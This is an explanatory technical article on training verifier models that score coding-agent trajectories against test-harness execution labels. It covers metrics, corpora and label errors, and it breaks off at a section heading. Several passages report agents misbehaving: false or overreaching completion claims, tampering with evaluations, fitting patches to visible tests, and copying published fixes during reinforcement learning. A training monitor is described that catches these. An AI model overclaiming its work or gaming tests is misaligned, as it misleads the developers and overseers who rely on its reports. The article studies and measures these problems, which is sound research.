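# Training verifiers on agent trajectories with execution labels

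## Agents, trajectories, execution labels and verifiers

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line and a file editor, runs each action the model writes, and returns the result as the model's next input. A coding agent uses these tools on a software project, most often to fix a reported bug. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, made up of the agent's messages, its actions and the environment's output.

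After the agent finishes, a separate program outside its control, called the test harness, can run tests on the changed code. The result gives the trajectory an execution label of success or failure, which does not depend on anything the agent wrote about its own work. Researchers collect thousands of these labelled trajectories and train a second model, called a verifier, to predict the label from the trajectory alone. The term "verifier" also covers any other model or procedure that scores whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier is execution-free if it only reads the trajectory and execution-based if it runs its own tests.

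### One bug fix, from issue to label

A fictional Python library has a short function that converts durations into minutes. A user files a bug report, usually called an issue, because `minutes("1h30m")` returns 60 instead of 90.

```python
def minutes(text):
    if "h" in text:
        return int(text.split("h")[0]) * 60
    return int(text.rstrip("m"))
```

If the text contains an "h", the function reads the number before it and ignores whatever comes after.

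The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project's code. It writes that it will look for the function, runs a search command, and gets a file path back. It opens the file, calls `minutes("1h30m")` to reproduce the bug, and the output is `60`. Then it replaces the third line with two new ones.

```python
        hours, rest = text.split("h")
        return int(hours) * 60 + int(rest.rstrip("m"))
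```

The same call now prints `90`. The agent writes, "The fix works, and the function now handles all duration formats," and submits its patch, the list of lines to remove and add.

The harness takes a clean copy of the project, applies the patch and runs four tests that the agent has never seen. Two check the repair, requiring "1h30m" to give 90 and "1h05m" to give 65. Both failed on the old code and pass now. The other two check behaviour that was already right. "45m" still gives 45, but "2h", which should give 120, now fails. Nothing follows the "h", so the new code tries to turn an empty string into a number and Python stops with an error. Because one of the four tests fails, the label is failure.

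The two tests of the repair are called fail-to-pass tests because they fail before a correct fix and pass after it. The two that check existing behaviour are regression tests, also called pass-to-pass tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from both kinds of test. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that developers propose to a project) from 12 popular Python projects, and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and edited test files. They ran the developer's tests for each candidate before and after applying the developer's fix, and discarded the candidate if no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. An agent's patch succeeds only if it applies cleanly and every test passes. Most of the tests are regression tests, with a median of 51 per task, while 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

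A later survey, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), gives essentially the same criterion for success. Many verifier studies measure their results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers screened (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it, partly because some of its tests reject correct patches, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

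### Claim, observation and label

Three things in the duration example bear on whether the bug is gone. The agent's closing message is a claim. The printed `90` is an observation, because the environment produced it and it would be the same whatever the agent wrote next. The harness's failure result is the execution label. The observation is accurate but covers only one call, while the claim covers "all duration formats", and the label contradicts the claim.

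In use, a verifier receives the claim and the observation but not the label. A good verifier would detect that no command tried "2h", or work out from the patch what happens to that input, while a bad one would give a high score because the ending sounds confident. If confident endings usually accompany passing tests in the training data, the bad verifier will appear nearly as good as the good one, at least until it scores an agent that is confidently wrong.

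Such agents are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents gave to developers in real sessions and compared them with the records of the work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was contradicted by the records or went further than they could support. One case resembles the duration example. A user reported missing database tables, and the agent added calls to create them and said the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The same errors came back after a restart. The agent had added the calls, but its claim about their effect was false because its routine discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did.

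Sometimes the trajectory is enough to refute the claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a codebase and reported that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of the files, including one with a planted defect that the review missed. A verifier could catch this by counting file accesses. Catching the "2h" error is harder because it takes reasoning about code that nobody ran. In general, observations cover only the commands the agent chose to run.

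Claims of failure may deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that were building other agents with the record of what the builders did. All nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure, though these numbers are small. Agents can also claim completion without writing a sentence. In AppWorld, one of the two benchmarks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents write no closing message and signal completion through a database entry.

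The execution label records only whether the tests passed, not whether the agent reported its work honestly. An agent can describe a failed attempt accurately, or fix the bug and misreport how it tested the fix.

### Why train a verifier when tests exist

The main reason to train a verifier is that tests are usually missing when they would be most useful. SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the same pull request as the human solution, so they exist only because somebody has already fixed the bug. A developer who gives an agent a new bug has no such tests, and *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) gives this as its motive for training a verifier. Substitutes for tests are also scarce. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits 38,241 real conversations with coding agents into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the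 point where the agent says it has finished. Of these segments, 6% had a record of whether the project accepted the related pull request, and 4% had a measure of how much of the agent's code survived into the final version.

The effort and expense of setting up tests are another reason, though a weaker one than they used to be. Running a project's tests requires an environment with the right versions of the code and its dependencies. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 Python projects but prepared environments for only 11 of the projects. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and it yielded 2,438 usable tasks. The automated pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025) has since built tasks with their environments for an average of $0.045 each, but it succeeded for only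 269 of 671 issues.

Pass/fail results are also coarse, as *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) emphasises. Tests cannot rank two patches that both pass or two that both fail, so the patch that breaks only "2h" gets the same label as an empty patch. A verifier scores each patch between 0 and 1, so it can rank them. This advantage is limited because the verifier usually learns from the same pass/fail labels. Its score estimates how likely a patch is to pass, not how good the patch is.

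Verifier scores have three main uses:

- **Choosing among attempts.** The agent tries the same task several times and the user keeps the attempt with the highest score.
- **Filtering training data.** Developers keep the high-scoring trajectories and train the next agent to imitate them.
- **Rewarding an agent.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A verifier in this role is called a reward model.

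How much harm a verifier's errors do depends on how its scores are used. When a user picks the highest-scoring of eight attempts, a wrong score matters only if it changes which attempt scores highest. When the verifier filters training data, the same error can put a failed trajectory among the examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning is the most vulnerable because every score affects training, and the agent can learn to do whatever raises the score, including making better-sounding claims.

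### From mathematics problems to agents

The method comes from work on school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 word problems and trained one language model, the generator, to write out solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether it reached the correct final answer. A separate model, the verifier, then learned to output the probability that a given solution was correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the system returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, this helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger, but with small training sets it did not help. The researchers attribute this to the verifier overfitting to the correct answers before it learns what sound reasoning looks like.

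Several of their findings recur with agents. Some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and still counted as correct. With a 6-billion-parameter model, results improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem rose to 400, then declined, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than the reverse, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

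In SWE-Gym, which first appeared in December 2024, Pan and colleagues applied the idea to coding agents, using trajectories instead of solutions and test results instead of final answers. A mathematics solution is almost entirely the generator's own text, but a trajectory also contains output from the environment, which gives the verifier evidence that the agent did not write. Trajectories are also far longer. The successful ones that Pan and colleagues collected averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Hu and Chong cite a newer benchmark whose trajectories run from 53 to 532 turns and average millions of tokens.

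### Four measures, computed on one table

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks twice each, and a verifier scores all eight attempts. The numbers are invented.

| Task | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, success | 0.3, failure |
| B | 0.6, success | 0.8, failure |
| C | 0.4, failure | 0.7, success |
| D | 0.1, failure | 0.2, failure |

**Pass@k** is the share of tasks with at least one success among k attempts. Three of the four tasks (A, B and C) meet this condition, so Pass@2 is 75%. Pass@k doesn't depend on the verifier, and it is the highest success rate that any method of choosing among the attempts can reach.

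**Best@k** is the share of tasks where the highest-scoring of k attempts succeeds. The verifier scores the successful attempt higher on A and C but the failed one higher on B, and both attempts on D failed. Best@2 is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Choosing at random would give 37.5% on average, since three of the eight attempts succeeded. Shum and colleagues call Best@k "RM@k", and *V-STaR* (2024) uses "Best-of-k" for the selection procedure.

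**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, and random guessing gives 0.5. Three successes and five failures make 15 pairs. The verifier misorders two of them, because B's failed attempt at 0.8 outranks the successes at 0.7 and 0.6, so the AUC is 13/15, or about 0.87.

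That figure somewhat overstates the verifier's ability. Most of the 15 pairs compare attempts at different tasks, and a verifier can order those correctly just by giving lower scores to attempts at harder tasks. Only three pairs compare two attempts at the same task, and the verifier orders two of them correctly. A verifier can therefore have a high AUC pooled over many tasks and still be mediocre at choosing between attempts at the same task.

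**Calibration error** asks whether the scores can be read as probabilities. The usual version, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the attempts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the bin's success rate and $\text{conf}$ its average score. Shum and colleagues use ten bins on 16,000 trajectories, but two are enough for eight attempts. The four scores above 0.5 average 0.75, and three of those four attempts succeeded, so the gap between success rate and average score is zero. The four scores below 0.5 average 0.25, and none of those attempts succeeded, so the gap is 0.25. Each bin holds half the attempts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

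Calibration can change while the ranking stays fixed. If the verifier had given scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 instead of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, Best@2 and AUC would not change, but the ECE would nearly double to about 0.24. This doesn't matter if the score is only used to pick the best of several attempts. It matters if the score is used as a reward, because B's failed attempt would receive a reward of 0.98 instead of 0.8. Conversely, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.375, the overall success rate, has zero calibration error but an AUC of 0.5, so it can't help choose between attempts.

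## Audits of the labels: what a test result records

AUC, Best@k and calibration error all measure a verifier against the execution label, as if the label were always correct. The label's accuracy depends on the tasks, tests and agents used to build the corpus, and a verifier trained on that corpus also learns the labeling errors.

### How researchers build a labelled corpus

Building a corpus takes five steps: collect tasks, set up a working environment for each, check the tests, let an agent attempt the tasks, and run the harness on the results. In SWE-Gym the second step was the bottleneck. Pan and colleagues considered only Python projects with more than 500 stars and 500 pull requests, and used a script to turn these projects' pull requests into tasks. No script could reliably install the right dependencies for each version of each project, so the team worked them out by hand from configuration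 files and documentation. That work and the test runs account for the human and processor hours that SWE-Gym took, and the finished environments fill 6 terabytes.

Pan and colleagues checked the tests much as SWE-bench does, keeping a task if the reference fix (the human developer's patch) passed more tests than the original code did. This shows that the tests can distinguish that fix from the original code, but not that they would reject a plausible but faulty patch or accept a correct patch that differs from the developer's. In the duration example, the tests would still pass this check without the "2h" case, and the agent's faulty patch would then have been labeled a success.

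Few pull requests come with both an issue and tests, so Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *R2E-Gym* from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. They used rules and a language model to pick out interesting commits. They used a commit's existing fail-to-pass tests, or generated some if it had none. A language model then wrote the issue text by working backwards from the code change. Its first attempts were too generic, so the team also showed it the failing tests, since human bug reports often include such details. This produced 8,135 tasks, 4,578 of them from projects that SWE-bench does not use.

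Synthetic issues worked about as well as real ones for training agents. Agents trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic issues solved 27.8% of test tasks, and agents trained on 400 from real issues solved 28.0%. These results are weak evidence about label quality, which the experiment did not measure. An issue written from the tests ought to match them better than one a user wrote before the tests existed, but that is a guess.

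Existing tasks also need rechecking. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took 13,558 tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench and tried to reproduce each one in its own environment. They succeeded for 10,662, so about a fifth dropped out before any agent attempted them.

Attempts are cheap to generate once the environments exist. *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), from the cloud company Together AI, is a corpus of 258,134 trajectories on 51,201 existing tasks, with four or eight attempts at most tasks. Together AI says the corpus cost $130,000 to generate, or about 50 cents per trajectory.

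### The main corpora

Three other corpora are of similar or intermediate size. The cloud company Nebius ran an agent on SWE-rebench, a collection of real GitHub issues, and described the results in *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025). The tasks in *SWE-smith* (2025) are synthetic bugs. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine programming languages. The table combines the counts for these three corpora with those from Together AI and from Nebius' comparison of earlier corpora. OpenHands and SWE-agent are open-source scaffolds.

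| Corpus | Trajectories | Passing | Source agents | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 6,055 | 491 (8%) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands |
| R2E-Gym | 3,231 | all | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simplified OpenHands |
| SWE-smith | 49,897 | 21,513 (43%) | Mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent |
| SWE-rebench (Nebius) | 67,074 | 32,161 (48%) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | OpenHands |
| CoderForge-Preview | 258,134 | 155,144 (60%) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | OpenHands |
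| Open-SWE-Traces | 207,489 | 65,244 (31%) | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | OpenHands, SWE-agent |

Two of these figures are uncertain. Jain and colleagues report 3,321 successful trajectories for R2E-Gym, while Nebius and Together AI both count 3,231 in the released data. Ahmad and colleagues give a pass rate of about 40.6% for Open-SWE-Traces, but their count of 65,244 successes is 31.4% of the total. At the higher rate, that count would imply a total of about 161,000 trajectories, so the rate may refer to a subset.

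The pass share depends on more than an agent's ability. Nebius and Together AI both ran Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands on SWE-rebench tasks, but 48% of attempts passed in Nebius's corpus and 58% in the SWE-rebench part of Together AI's. They used slightly different versions of OpenHands, and Together AI kept only tasks that were valid in its own execution setup, which may explain much of the gap. The R2E-Gym release is an extreme case because it contains only successes. It suits training an agent by imitation, but training a verifier also requires failures.

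CoderForge-Preview and Open-SWE-Traces contain the most failures of the corpora in the table. The roughly 103,000 failures in CoderForge-Preview all come from one model in one scaffold. Together AI warns that agents trained on this dataset may do worse with other scaffolds, and that the dataset contains mostly bug fixes and no users who step in halfway. The same concerns apply to a verifier trained on it. Open-SWE-Traces is more varied, with two models and two scaffolds.

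The corpora are also less independent than they appear in the table. CoderForge-Preview takes all its tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses these three and SWE-Gym, with two further models making 3 to 12 attempts at each task. Such projects add agents and attempts but keep the old tests, so one bad test can mislabel trajectories in several corpora.

Before release, most teams also remove some of the failures. Nebius dropped attempts whose patch would not apply to the code. Ahmad and colleagues dropped empty patches, attempts that ran out of turns and attempts with malformed tool use. When Hu and Chong prepared CoderForge-Preview for training a verifier, they discarded another 16% of the trajectories for being longer than 64,000 tokens or having no patch. The remaining failures mostly look like finished work, so they are harder for a verifier to detect. Detecting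 them is also more useful, because a simple program can already spot a missing patch.

In CoderForge-Preview, failed attempts take 18% to 28% more steps on average than successful ones, depending on the task source, so a verifier could predict the label better than chance by counting steps.

### Correcting an agent's predictions from the log

A label can cover a single command as well as a whole attempt. Ge and colleagues train agents to predict what each command will do before running it. To produce training examples, they had a strong agent work through the tasks and fill in two fields before every command. The check field predicted whether a test or reproduction script would pass, fail or give no result, and the exit field predicted whether the command would finish without an error. A fixed program then read the real outcome from the logged output and overwrote the agent's entry wherever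 the two differed, which changed 59,212 check fields and 17,407 exit fields.

Ge and colleagues do not report what share of the fields this is, but their other statistics imply that their corpus of repository tasks has about 230,700 steps. If the counts cover only that corpus, the program changed about 26% of the check fields and 7.5% of the exit fields. The shares are lower if the counts also include their corpus of command-line tasks.

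The figure of a quarter is less alarming than it sounds because it counts mistaken forecasts about individual commands, not false claims to have finished a task. Many of these mistakes are also less serious than predicting a pass and getting a failure, because the agent had forecast a test outcome for a command that produced none. Apart from the final submissions, only 30,178 steps in the repository corpus ended up with a definite pass or fail in the check field. On the same assumption about coverage, at least 29,000 of the 59,212 corrections must therefore have replaced a predicted pass or fail with "no result".

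The program also left the agent's verdict uncorrected on the last step, where the agent submits its work and makes the claim that matters most for a verifier. The corpus contains only solved tasks, so a verdict of success there was bound to agree with the tests, and ANTE therefore gives no rate of false success claims. Its method is still useful to verifier builders, because a program with fixed rules can label thousands of intermediate steps from output already in the log, without running another model.

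### Tests that do not match the task

Even a correctly read log gives an unreliable label if the test itself is wrong. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, audited the training tasks it builds from pull requests. The team considers the before-and-after check of the tests necessary but too weak, so it also assesses whether each task's instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requires.

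Some task instructions are only a few words long, or depend on private discussions that the agent can't read. Some tests check functions unrelated to the described problem. Others require the agent to match details of the developer's own solution. In some cases these details include a spelling mistake in the expected output, so an agent that solves the stated problem but spells the word correctly gets a failure label.

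The Qwen Team built a quality judge to find such tasks in bulk. The judge is a language-model agent that explores the project, runs commands, reads the tests and votes several times on each question. The team scored its verdicts against human annotations using F1, which combines precision and recall. Across five versions of the judge, F1 was between 91% and 95% on whether the instructions were clear, but only between 75% and 81% on whether the tests matched them. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from source code which behaviour the tests cover. It did best on this question when it could also see the reference fix.

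The judge is good enough to filter tasks but not to certify them. When the Qwen Team used it to clean the tasks for reinforcement learning, the trained agent improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and did about as well as before on SWE-bench Verified.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible to pass by doing what the issue asks. In its audit, the Qwen Team sorted SWE-rebench tasks by how often one of its models solved them, and found a much larger share of bad tasks among those the model never solved than among those it solved often.

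Together AI's figures give a rough idea of how many labels this could affect. In CoderForge-Preview, the agent failed all eight attempts on about 20% of the R2E-Gym tasks and 26% of the SWE-rebench tasks, and all four attempts on 35% of the SWE-smith tasks. Multiplying these shares by the number of trajectories from each source gives roughly 79,000 failed trajectories on tasks the agent never solved, about three-quarters of all failures in the corpus.

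Many of those tasks are probably just difficult, and the Qwen Team's result comes from another model and only one of the three sources. Still, if bad tasks are common among the unsolved ones, failure labels deserve less trust than their number suggests. Unsolved tasks also do little to help a verifier tell good work from bad, because they have no successful attempt for comparison.

### Passes obtained by shortcuts

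Success labels have a different weakness in that they don't show whether an agent worked out a fix or found an existing one, because the harness checks only the final code. After closing several known loopholes, the Qwen Team reviewed how one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, behaved on training tasks. Overall, 60% of the attempts passed.

The review covered two groups of suspicious behaviour. The first is exploiting the environment, for example by tampering with the evaluation or fitting a patch to the visible tests. Individual behaviours of this kind appeared in 4% to 30% of attempts. With the loopholes closed, the pass rate for each was below the overall 60%.

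The second group covers active searches for an existing solution. The model looked up a fix from outside the project in 7% of attempts, and 62% of these passed. It retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of these passed. Retrieval accounts for only about 5% of all passes, but the association is in the wrong direction, so a verifier trained on these labels could learn to score an attempt higher for containing such a search.

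The problem can grow much larger when the test result is the agent's reward. The Qwen Team compared two versions of Qwen-Turbo, trained with and without an automated monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour. The rates below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
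| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The unmonitored agent has the higher pass rate, but the monitor flagged about four in ten of its passes overall and more than half on SWE-bench Verified. The monitor is automated and makes errors, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to those errors.

Other training setups look cleaner. During reinforcement learning, Ge and colleagues screened for every command that touched a test file or started a test run. The screen flagged 2,442 commands, and they judged none of them to be an attempt to cheat. But it covered only tampering with tests, so it would not have caught an agent searching for a published fix. Ahmad and colleagues checked every command in their trajectories for a similar behavior, looking for solutions in the project's history. They discarded attempts that did this or changed the tests.

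Whether a shortcut makes the label wrong depends on what the verifier is for. If the agent copies the project's own later fix, the patch is probably correct, so "success" is accurate for the code. But it is misleading about the agent's work, because a new bug has no published fix to copy. If the patch passes only because the agent fitted it to the tests, the label is wrong about both the code and the agent's work.

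An agent can also pass the tests with poor work, without taking any shortcut. *AgentLens* (2026) graded the process behind 1,136 passing trajectories and classed 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as "lucky passes", where a weak process still ended in a correct patch. Its grading separates lucky passes from attempts that took an unusual but sound route.

Lucky passes are correctly labeled as passes. A verifier that predicts outcomes should learn that careless attempts sometimes succeed, and one that predicted failure for all of them would be wrong about these 122. Lucky passes become a problem when developers use the label to choose examples for the next agent to imitate, because about one in nine of the "successful" examples would then demonstrate bad habits.

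### What label errors do to a verifier's scores

A short calculation shows which of these errors do the most damage. Let $p$ be the true chance that an attempt is right, given everything visible in its trajectory. Suppose that wrong work passes the tests with probability $a$, and right work fails them with probability $b$. An attempt can pass by being right and escaping a false failure, or by being wrong and slipping through, so

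$$P(\text{pass}) = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A verifier that learns to predict labels is never given $p$. With enough data, its score approaches the probability of passing, which is the right-hand side.

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an attempt with a true chance of 0.9 gets a score of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and one with a true chance of 0.1 gets 0.17. These rates are only illustrative, since none of the audits measured either one directly. The errors narrow the range of scores but keep their order, as they do whenever $a + b$ is less than 1. If a user only wants the best of several attempts, such errors do little harm beyond making the verifier slower to train.

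Errors in the labels spoil the verifier's calibration. Work that scores 0.73 can be right 90% of the time. The usual calibration check won't reveal this, because it compares scores with the same faulty labels. Of the attempts that score 0.73, 73% do pass the tests, so the measured calibration error is zero. If the rate $a$ at which wrong work passes and the rate $b$ at which correct work fails were known, the true chance could be recovered by subtracting $a$ from the score and dividing by $1-a-b$. Estimating those rates requires an audit by people or by a better set of tests.

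Label errors also limit how well even a perfect verifier can score. Suppose half of all attempts are right and a verifier judges every attempt correctly. With the same error rates, the tests disagree with it on 20% of the right attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 85% and its measured AUC is about 0.85. A verifier with an imperfect benchmark score may be making mistakes, or it may be correct where the tests are wrong.

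So far the calculation has assumed that $a$ and $b$ are the same for all attempts. The audits suggest that they are not. Tests miss particular kinds of fault, and they reject particular kinds of correct solution. Suppose one recognisable kind of wrong work passes half the time, so that $a = 0.5$ for that kind, while $b$ stays at 0.2. An attempt of this kind with a true chance of 0.1 gets a score of

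$$0.5 + (1 - 0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.1 = 0.53$$

An ordinary attempt with a true 0.5 chance of being correct gets a score of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. The verifier now ranks work that is probably wrong above work that is as likely to be right as wrong, so even a user who only wants the best of several attempts can end up with the wrong one. An agent rewarded with these scores would learn to produce more of the overrated work.

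The reversal happens only if the verifier can recognise the kind of work from the trajectory. Otherwise, it can only learn the average error rate. Patches fitted to visible tests would often be recognisable, because the trajectory shows the agent reading a test and then writing code for exactly the cases in it. The same could happen in the duration example. If few projects tested whole hours, patches that handle "1h30m" but not "2h" would usually pass, and the verifier would learn to score them highly.

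Bad tasks have the opposite effect and lower the score. If a test requires the developer's spelling mistake, nearly all correct work fails, so $b$ is close to 1. Nearly all incorrect work fails too, so $a$ is close to 0, and the score falls to about zero regardless of the attempt's quality. This doesn't affect the choice among attempts at that task, since they all get the same label. But the verifier may also learn to give low scores to good work on other tasks whenever the issue is short or vague.

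Collecting more trajectories averages out accidental errors, so the scores settle on the formula's values. But errors tied to a kind of work or task remain, and the verifier learns them more precisely. Adding a second corpus may not help if it reuses the same tasks and tests. The remedy is to repair the tests or remove the bad tasks, as the Qwen Team did with its quality judge.

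## How a verifier is trained, and how accurate it is on unseen tasks

The simplest kind of trained verifier is a language model that reads the record of an attempt and outputs yes or no. Pan and colleagues trained one on SWE-Gym, and many later verifiers for coding agents are variations on their method.

### A verifier that answers with one word

The input is the issue, the trajectory and the final patch. The instructions ask whether the agent completed the task, covered the edge cases, left errors in the solution and checked that it worked. The model must answer YES or NO, and the execution label determines which answer is right. The loss for one trajectory is

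$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{issue, trajectory, patch})$$

This is close to zero when the model already gives the right word a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. In use, the verifier's score compares the two words. If $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$ are their log probabilities, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(l_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(l_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(l_{\text{no}})}$$

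If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60, NO 0.20 and other words the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

Each trajectory contributes one term to the loss, regardless of its length, and that term doesn't show which of the thousands of tokens decided the outcome. The verifier will therefore learn to rely on real evidence over confident wording only if the training data include enough attempts where the two conflict.

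Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts. Of the successful attempts, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 came from the agent that the verifier would later judge. This dataset is small for a 32-billion-parameter model, and the verifier may have overfit, a problem Cobbe and colleagues had in mathematics. When the verifier chose among eight attempts, the chosen attempt succeeded on 27.2% of tasks if training updated all the weights, and on 29.8% if it updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The LoRA run also made at most two passes over the data instead of five, so the difference may come from either change.

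Using equal numbers of successes and failures stops the model from answering NO by default, but it also shifts the scores. A score of 0.5 means that the evidence points neither way, not that the attempt has an even chance. The agent in this experiment succeeded on 20.6% of its single attempts, so a score $s$ corresponds to a true chance $p$ given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.206}{0.794}$$

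With this correction, a score of 0.8 means a chance of about 51%. The order of the scores stays the same.

The main test used SWE-bench Verified, whose projects do not overlap with those in SWE-Gym. A single attempt solved 20.6% of tasks. With sixteen attempts per task, at least one was correct on 42.8% of tasks (Pass@16), and the verifier picked a correct one on 32.0% (Best@16). The verifier thus captured about half of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. On roughly 54 of the 500 tasks, it picked a wrong attempt when a correct one was available.

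A year later, the two Qwen3-Coder agents in Shum and colleagues' experiments solved 51.6% and 67.0% of the same benchmark in a single attempt. Both rates are higher than SWE-Gym's agent could reach even with perfect selection from sixteen attempts.

### The same verifier on newer agents

Shum and colleagues also ran SWE-Gym's verifier on those newer agents. On the weaker of the two, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the verifier had an AUC of 0.776. But when it chose among 32 attempts at each task, the chosen attempt succeeded 51.2% of the time, slightly less than the 51.6% for a single attempt. With the stronger agent, the success rate was 65.4% when the verifier chose among 32 attempts, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt.

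Shum and colleagues' own verifier, SWE-RM, uses the same one-word loss but was trained on newer trajectories and far more of them. Its AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash was 0.783, less than 0.01 higher, yet selection with it reached 62.0%. This is a real example of the problem in the earlier four-task table, where a verifier with a good pooled AUC was weaker at selection within tasks. A verifier that occasionally gives a bad attempt a very high score loses little AUC, but it has many chances to make that mistake when there are 32 candidates.

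Length may also have hurt the older verifier. Pan and colleagues trained it on trajectories of at most 32,000 tokens, but only 12.5% of the trajectories in Shum and colleagues' test of different limits were that short. The older verifier was also poorly calibrated on Qwen3-Coder-Flash, with an error of 0.223. The likely cause is that this newer agent's trajectories differ from those the verifier was trained on. The balanced training data can't explain the poor calibration, because the agent does succeed about half the time.

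### A verifier that writes an analysis first

A one-word verifier answers without first writing out any reasoning. In SWE-Critix, published in October 2026, Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write an analysis of the trajectory before giving its verdict.

The test set contains all attempts at a random fifth of the issues in the filtered CoderForge-Preview corpus, or 43,445 trajectories. A second set of 10,390 trajectories contains one success and one failure from every remaining issue that had both outcomes. The reinforcement learning set has about 109,000 trajectories. It contains all the other failures from the non-test issues and an equal number of successes, spread over as many issues as possible.

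Hu and Chong gave the 10,390 paired trajectories to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which acted as a teacher. For each pair, it compared the success with the failure and described how each attempt proceeded, what mistakes it contained and why it succeeded or failed. In the duration example, comparing the faulty patch with one that handles "2h" would make the missing case easy to spot. Hu and Chong then split each comparison into a separate analysis of each attempt, because the verifier judges one attempt at a time when in use. They fine-tuned their model to reproduce the analysis and the verdict.

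Most of what the model learns at this stage comes from the teacher, because the loss covers every word of the analysis and the label determines only the verdict. The teacher also explains outcomes that the tests have already decided, so it may give a plausible reason for a failure that nobody could have predicted from the attempt alone. *Dockerless* (2026) instead has its teacher reach a verdict and keeps only the analyses whose verdict matches the label.

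Reinforcement learning then uses the labels without any teacher. The model writes eight analyses of each trajectory, and each one earns +1 if its verdict agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each analysis with a right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each with a wrong verdict gets −1.73. Training makes the right analyses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. If all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the label has no effect.

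The label is still a single bit, but this method can favour lines of analysis that tend to end in the right verdict. It can't distinguish a sound analysis from a faulty one that happens to end correctly. Hu and Chong leave to future work whether the written analyses are coherent and grounded in the evidence. The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning took about 533 hours on 128 Huawei accelerators, while fine-tuning took 15 hours on 128 accelerators of a slightly older type.

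### What the accuracy figures show

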